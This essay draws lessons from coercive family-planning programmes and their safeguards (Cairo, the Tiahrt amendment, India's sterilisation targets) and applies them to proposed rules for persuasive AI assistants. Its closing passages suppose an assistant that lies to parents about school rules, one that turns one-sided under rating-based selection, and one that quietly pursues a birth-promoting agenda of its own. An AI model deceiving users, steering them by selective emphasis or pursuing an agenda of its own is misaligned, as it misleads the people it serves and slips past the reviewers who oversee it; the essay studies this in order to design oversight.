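An assistant that refused to persuade anyone would also do harm. Patient, truthful advice might have helped the couples in Uttar Pradesh who wanted no more children, and it can help with vaccines. Suppose 500,000 of the assistant's users have a daughter due for the HPV vaccine. If honest conversations raised uptake by one percentage point, 5,000 more girls would get it, and some of them would otherwise have developed cervical cancer.

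McKenna points out that public health programmes need people's cooperation, which makes it tempting to worry less about how to get it. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that existing efforts to prevent harm from AI persuasion focus more on bad outcomes than on bad methods. An assistant judged only by outcomes could lie to parents as long as their daughters got the vaccine. India's experience suggests that such lying would be a mistake even if only saving lives mattered, because vaccination suffered in the states where the deceptive and coercive sterilisation campaign had gone furthest.

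Truthful advice about having children can be valuable too. Suppose instead that Ana is 38, thinks she may want a third child one day, and asks the assistant to help plan the next five years of her career. It should tell her that waiting will make it harder to conceive, even though she didn't ask and the government would like her to have the child sooner. Staying silent to avoid influencing her would leave her worse informed about something she cares about.

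The assistant would be running a campaign if it gave the same warning to every 38-year-old woman because births were below target, regardless of what she had asked or whether she wanted children. The warning could be equally true and identically worded either way, so nobody could tell from Ana's conversation alone whether it was part of a campaign.

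## Which safeguards worked in family planning, and could they bind a persuasive AI?

A nurse with a quota can give the same advice as one without, so the rules that family planning programs adopted after their abuses deal mostly with the incentives around the advice, such as how staff are paid and what happens to people who refuse. Over about thirty years, these rules seem to have worked best when an outside body controlled the money and checked how it was spent. They worked badly in India, where officials kept their targets under a new name.

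### Cairo and the Tiahrt amendment

At the 1994 United Nations conference on population and development in Cairo, governments accepted that a state may have demographic goals, such as slower population growth. But they agreed not to impose these goals on family planning providers "in the form of targets or quotas for the recruitment ...".

In the United Nations agreement reached in Cairo, governments rejected coercion outright. But they only encouraged one another to rely mainly on education and voluntary measures rather than payments and penalties. They also agreed to monitor programmes for abuses. Under another clause, broadcasters who use dramas for advocacy should tell the public they are doing so and identify the sponsors. With such a rule, viewers of the Indian serial *Hum Log* would have known what it was promoting. However, the agreement was not a treaty, and no court could enforce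 it.

In 1998 the US Congress made similar rules binding on American aid, in an amendment named after the congressman Todd Tiahrt. USAID's *Requirements for Voluntary Family Planning Projects, The Tiahrt Amendment* (2022) gives the text, which has five requirements:

- Staff who deal with clients may not work to quotas for births, contraceptive users or users of a particular method.
- Projects may not pay people to accept contraception, or pay staff for reaching a quota.
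- Nobody may lose a right or benefit, such as health care, for refusing.
- Clients must receive comprehensible information about the risks and benefits of the method they choose.
- Projects may provide experimental methods only in a scientific study whose participants know the risks.

These rules would have outlawed most of what Indian officials did in 1976, from the teachers' quotas to the withheld rations. But USAID's *Guidance for Implementing the "Tiahrt" Requirements for Voluntary Family Planning Projects* (1999) shows that they have gaps. The amendment covers only projects that USAID supports, so an organisation could run its other clinics differently. It does not cover general publicity campaigns separate from any clinic. The ban on rewards applies only to those for reaching a set number, so projects may also pay staff more for each patient if a method takes more work or skill. In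 Bangladesh, motivators misled people to earn a fee for each patient, and the amendment might have allowed such a fee.

The rules also protect people who refuse contraception better than people who want it. They do not forbid paying a couple to have a child, which matters now that some governments want more births. In July 2025 the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, N. Chandrababu Naidu, promised a policy on population growth and called population "our strongest economic resource".

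*Audit of USAID's Effectiveness in Complying with Tiahrt Voluntary Family Planning Requirements* (USAID Office of Inspector General, 2008) provides the best evidence on compliance. USAID had reported three violations to Congress since 1998. In one, a partner organisation in Guatemala had broken the rules on quotas and on rewarding staff for meeting them. USAID's local office took nine months to tell Washington, which took another two to tell Congress. The report still met the 60-day legal deadline, which starts only when the head of the agency determines that a violation has occurred.

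The auditors found no violations in Bolivia, Ethiopia or Mali, and one of USAID's own reviews had prevented at least one violation. But some people running projects in Mali did not know the basic requirements, and none of the three country offices had a procedure for investigating violations when the auditors arrived, so the true number of violations could be higher than three. The amendment probably prevented some abuse, though Hardee and colleagues cite a judgement that it is "necessary but not sufficient" for free choice.

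The amendment is still law, according to KFF's *U.S. International Family Planning & Reproductive Health*, but USAID no longer exists. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has frozen or eliminated most American funding for family planning abroad. Because the amendment works as a condition on that aid, it no longer protects people in programs that have lost their funding.

### India's "expected levels of achievement"

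A junior health minister told the Lok Sabha (2002), the lower house of India's parliament, that the country had abandoned family planning targets on 1 April 1996. PRB, an American population research organisation, reports that at first clients in two states felt less pressure to accept sterilisation, and health workers there said their superiors no longer reprimanded them for missing targets.

Targets returned under a new name, "expected levels of achievement", according to The India Forum's *Women's Autonomy in an Era of Pro-Natalist Policies* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *India Target-Driven Sterilization Harming Women* (2012) reports that the central government stopped setting targets but states and districts kept them in practice. Near Jaipur in 1998, one nurse-midwife had a target of 53 cases for the year, up from 35 the year before. By 2015, village health workers in the same district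 earned 1,200 rupees for each woman they persuaded to be sterilised after two children, and 200 rupees after three. Their basic pay was 1,600 rupees a month.

The court case that tested this system began with a sterilisation camp at a school in Bihar on 7 January 2012. One surgeon sterilised 53 women in two hours, by torchlight, on school desks and without running water. State officials looked into some of the complaints and concluded that the camp had been a success, apart from an expired medicine. Devika Biswas, a health rights activist, did her own investigation and petitioned the Supreme Court.

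In November 2014, while the judges were considering her petition, 13 women died after sterilisation camps in Bilaspur district, Chhattisgarh. Surgeons had operated on 137 women over three days. According to BehanBox's *Mass Sterilisation Camps Violate Norms and Fail Women's Health Needs in Chhattisgarh* (2021), the surgeon R. K. Gupta operated on 83 of them in six hours. He blamed the deaths on substandard medicines and pressure to meet targets. In 2017, a court ordered the state to drop all charges against him.

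The medicine probably explains at least some of the deaths, because five people who had not had the operation also died, apparently after taking the same brand of tablet. Gupta also had an obvious reason to blame his superiors. The deaths are therefore weak evidence about targets. But 83 operations in six hours left little more than four minutes for each woman, and that speed is harder to explain without pressure for numbers. Poonam Muttreja of the Population Foundation of India says in *Indian sterilization targets remain in all but name, critics say* (Lincoln Daily News) that "the target mindset remains".

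In September 2016, in *Devika Biswas versus Union of India & Ors*, Justice Madan Lokur of the Supreme Court held the central government to its promise to end sterilization camps within three years. He ordered yearly public reports on deaths and inquiries, explanations in a language the patient understands, and about an hour for patients to change their minds. He noted that states seemed to be setting informal targets, but left it to their "good sense" to stop.

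Most of the safeguards did not work. Scroll.in reports that in the year after the Supreme Court banned sterilisation camps, sterilisations fell by only 5%, most states still worked to targets and none had a plan to phase out the camps. *Jashodhara Dasgupta One Year Since Supreme Court Banned Sterilisation Camps* (Agrawal, 2017) contains a similar account from Dasgupta, who had supplied evidence for the case. Chhattisgarh's lawyer had told the judges that the state no longer held camps, but BehanBox was still reporting them in 2021. New Lines Magazine describes annual two-week drives in which surgeons sterilise dozens of women in quick succession.

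Even the count of deaths was unreliable. The health ministry's database recorded 10 deaths from sterilisation in Chhattisgarh for the whole of 2014–15, but the court counted 13 from the Bilaspur camps alone.

### Does a programme need a target?

Defenders of targets argue that programmes lose focus without them, as Hayes said of Indonesia. India provides some support, since PRB reports that the number of family planning users fell in the year after the reform. Some couples who wanted contraception may have gone without because nobody visited them. But staff also had less reason to invent users, and people who would once have given in to pressure could now refuse, so the fall may also be a sign that the reform was working.

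The governments at Cairo proposed a different kind of goal, based on unmet need. They estimated that about 120 million more women would use contraception if they had better information, affordable services and more support from those around them. In a district of 1,000 couples, suppose 300 use contraception and another 200 want to but can't get it. The programme succeeds when those 200 can get it, and its staff then have no reason to pursue the other 500. To meet a target of 600 users, staff would have to recruit at least 100 couples who don't want contraception.

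Measuring unmet need answers most of the objection, because managers still have something to measure. But it works only if they find out what couples want. If they count new contraceptive users instead, they will soon be running a quota again.

### Rules for persuasive AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement.

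Suppose a ministry's AI assistant frightens Ana into having a third child. The ministry would argue that a healthy child is not a harm. Ana could point to her lost income and the risks of pregnancy, but she would also have to show that the assistant changed her decision. If it gave her only true arguments, all on one side, it might not count as deceptive. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far they can fine its public bodies. The law is therefore weakest against governments, which did most of the damage in family planning.

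Developers have written broader rules for their own models. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The other four are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A 2025 version was more specific and barred models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or concealing relevant facts.

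Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. Under its test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic also gives very high priority to Claude not undermining human oversight of AI.

Neither company's rules require proof of significant harm, so they would cover an assistant that quietly leaves out the drawbacks of having a baby, which the AI Act might not. But each company writes its own rules, can change them, and trains its models to follow them. India's health officials were in a similar position when they replaced targets with "expected levels of achievement".

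OpenAI says it relies on broad values because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Tiahrt amendment shows the appeal of this approach, since its precise ban on rewards for meeting quotas still allowed payments per patient. But relying on judgement is also risky, as in India, where the court trusted the good sense of officials who had other reasons to keep their targets.

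### Who should decide?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over that power, and in many cases should. OpenAI head Sam Altman and Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang argued for keeping humans in charge. Later that month, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

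Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that he wants AI to stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

That distinction is useful, but a campaign for births would blur it. Answering a parent's question is a task, but deciding that a country needs more children and answering 20 million people's questions with that in mind is closer to governing, even if each conversation looks like a task. Human control alone is also not enough, since people made every decision in the five fertility campaigns.

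### Do trained values carry over?

A written rule helps only if the model follows it in situations its developers did not foresee. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

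The first result is encouraging, because giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. An assistant that refuses to manipulate people in a short test about politics might still manipulate them after months of conversation about a family's health. Developers need to test the assistant in the job it will do, because its score on cases it has trained on is weak evidence of how it will behave there.

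### Six rules for a persuader

The table adapts the family planning rules to an AI system. The right-hand column is a proposal based on the history, and nobody seems to have tried the whole set.

| Family planning rule | Counterpart for persuasive AI |
|---|---|
| No quotas for staff (Cairo, Tiahrt) | No numerical target: developers don't train or reward the assistant for the number of people it persuades |
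| Dramas that promote a cause name their sponsors (Cairo) | Disclosed aims: the assistant says who pays for it and what they want people to do |
| No lost benefits for refusing (Tiahrt); an hour to reconsider (Devika Biswas) | Easy refusal: one "no" ends the subject, costs nothing and stays private |
| Ready access to methods other than sterilisation (a former USAID policy) | Reversible means first: the assistant never arranges a permanent step in the conversation that proposes it |
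| Monitoring for abuses (Cairo); reports to Congress (Tiahrt) | Independent complaints: an outside body hears them and reads a random sample of conversations |
| Three years to end the camps (Devika Biswas) | Expiry date: the campaign stops on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it |

The rule on targets is harder to enforce for AI. A nurse knows whether she has a quota, but an assistant can acquire something like one during training without anyone writing it down. If a developer keeps whichever version produces the most agreement, this works much like a target. Inspectors would therefore need to see the model's instructions and how the developer trained and chose it. USAID let projects count users for planning, and a ministry could do the same if it kept those counts from the people training the assistant.

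Disclosure is easier to check but probably weaker. In the shopping experiment described in the previous section, a warning that the assistant would promote certain products made little difference to what people chose.

The rule "reversible means first" suits contraception, where a couple can start with the pill. It protects people much less in a campaign for births, because nobody can reverse having a child, and the rule could at most slow the decision.

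A safeguard can also take choices away. In 1979 India's government banned sterilisation for 75 vulnerable tribal groups, supposedly to protect them from coercion, and Chhattisgarh revoked the order only in 2018. The India Forum argues that the real aim was to increase these groups' numbers. An AI assistant that refused to discuss sterilisation with poor women would also limit their choices, whatever its developer intended.

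### Testing the rules on a vaccination assistant

A hypothetical health ministry wants 90,000 of the country's 100,000 twelve-year-old girls to have the HPV vaccine. So far 70,000 have had it. The ministry hires a company to build an assistant for the other 30,000 girls' parents, including Ana and Joseph.

The draft contract includes a bonus if the country reaches 90,000. To earn it, the company would have to persuade two-thirds of the remaining families, and the obvious way to do that would be to train the assistant to maximise bookings. The first rule removes the bonus before anyone has talked to a parent. The ministry could instead pay for accurate answers and for quick appointments for parents who want them.

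Suppose the assistant nevertheless starts telling hesitant parents that schools will turn away unvaccinated girls, which is false. Joseph rings the school, learns the truth and complains. Even without his complaint, the outside body would probably find the problem. If one conversation in 1,000 contained the claim, a random sample of 2,000 would include at least one such conversation about 86% of the time, and reviewers could check the claim by phoning a school.

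They would find a one-sided assistant much harder to catch. Suppose the company regularly compares two versions and keeps the one that parents rate as more helpful. Parents like short, reassuring answers. After a year, the assistant answers Ana's question about side effects in one accurate sentence, then spends three paragraphs on a woman who died of cervical cancer. It has named its sponsor, it has no target for bookings, and Ana is free to say no. Reviewers who read her conversation find nothing false, but she books the appointment without learning what she asked about.

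The Tiahrt requirement for comprehensible information would help here, though the six rules omit it. The outside body could ask a sample of parents, including those who refused, to name the common side effects. If parents who used the assistant knew less than those who had read the ministry's leaflet, the body would have found a problem not visible in any single conversation.

The rules would also leave some girls unprotected. Suppose 10,000 parents said no, and an honest second conversation a month later would have changed the minds of 3%. Ending the subject after one refusal would leave 300 more girls unvaccinated. The assistant could reduce that number by asking parents whether they would like a reminder.

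All six rules work best when somebody has openly set the aim. If an assistant deployed to discuss vaccines began encouraging larger families on its own judgement, there would be no bonus to remove and no sponsor to name. Reviewers checking its claims about the vaccine might ignore a friendly remark about a third child. They would have to look for patterns in what it said about subjects it wasn't deployed to discuss.
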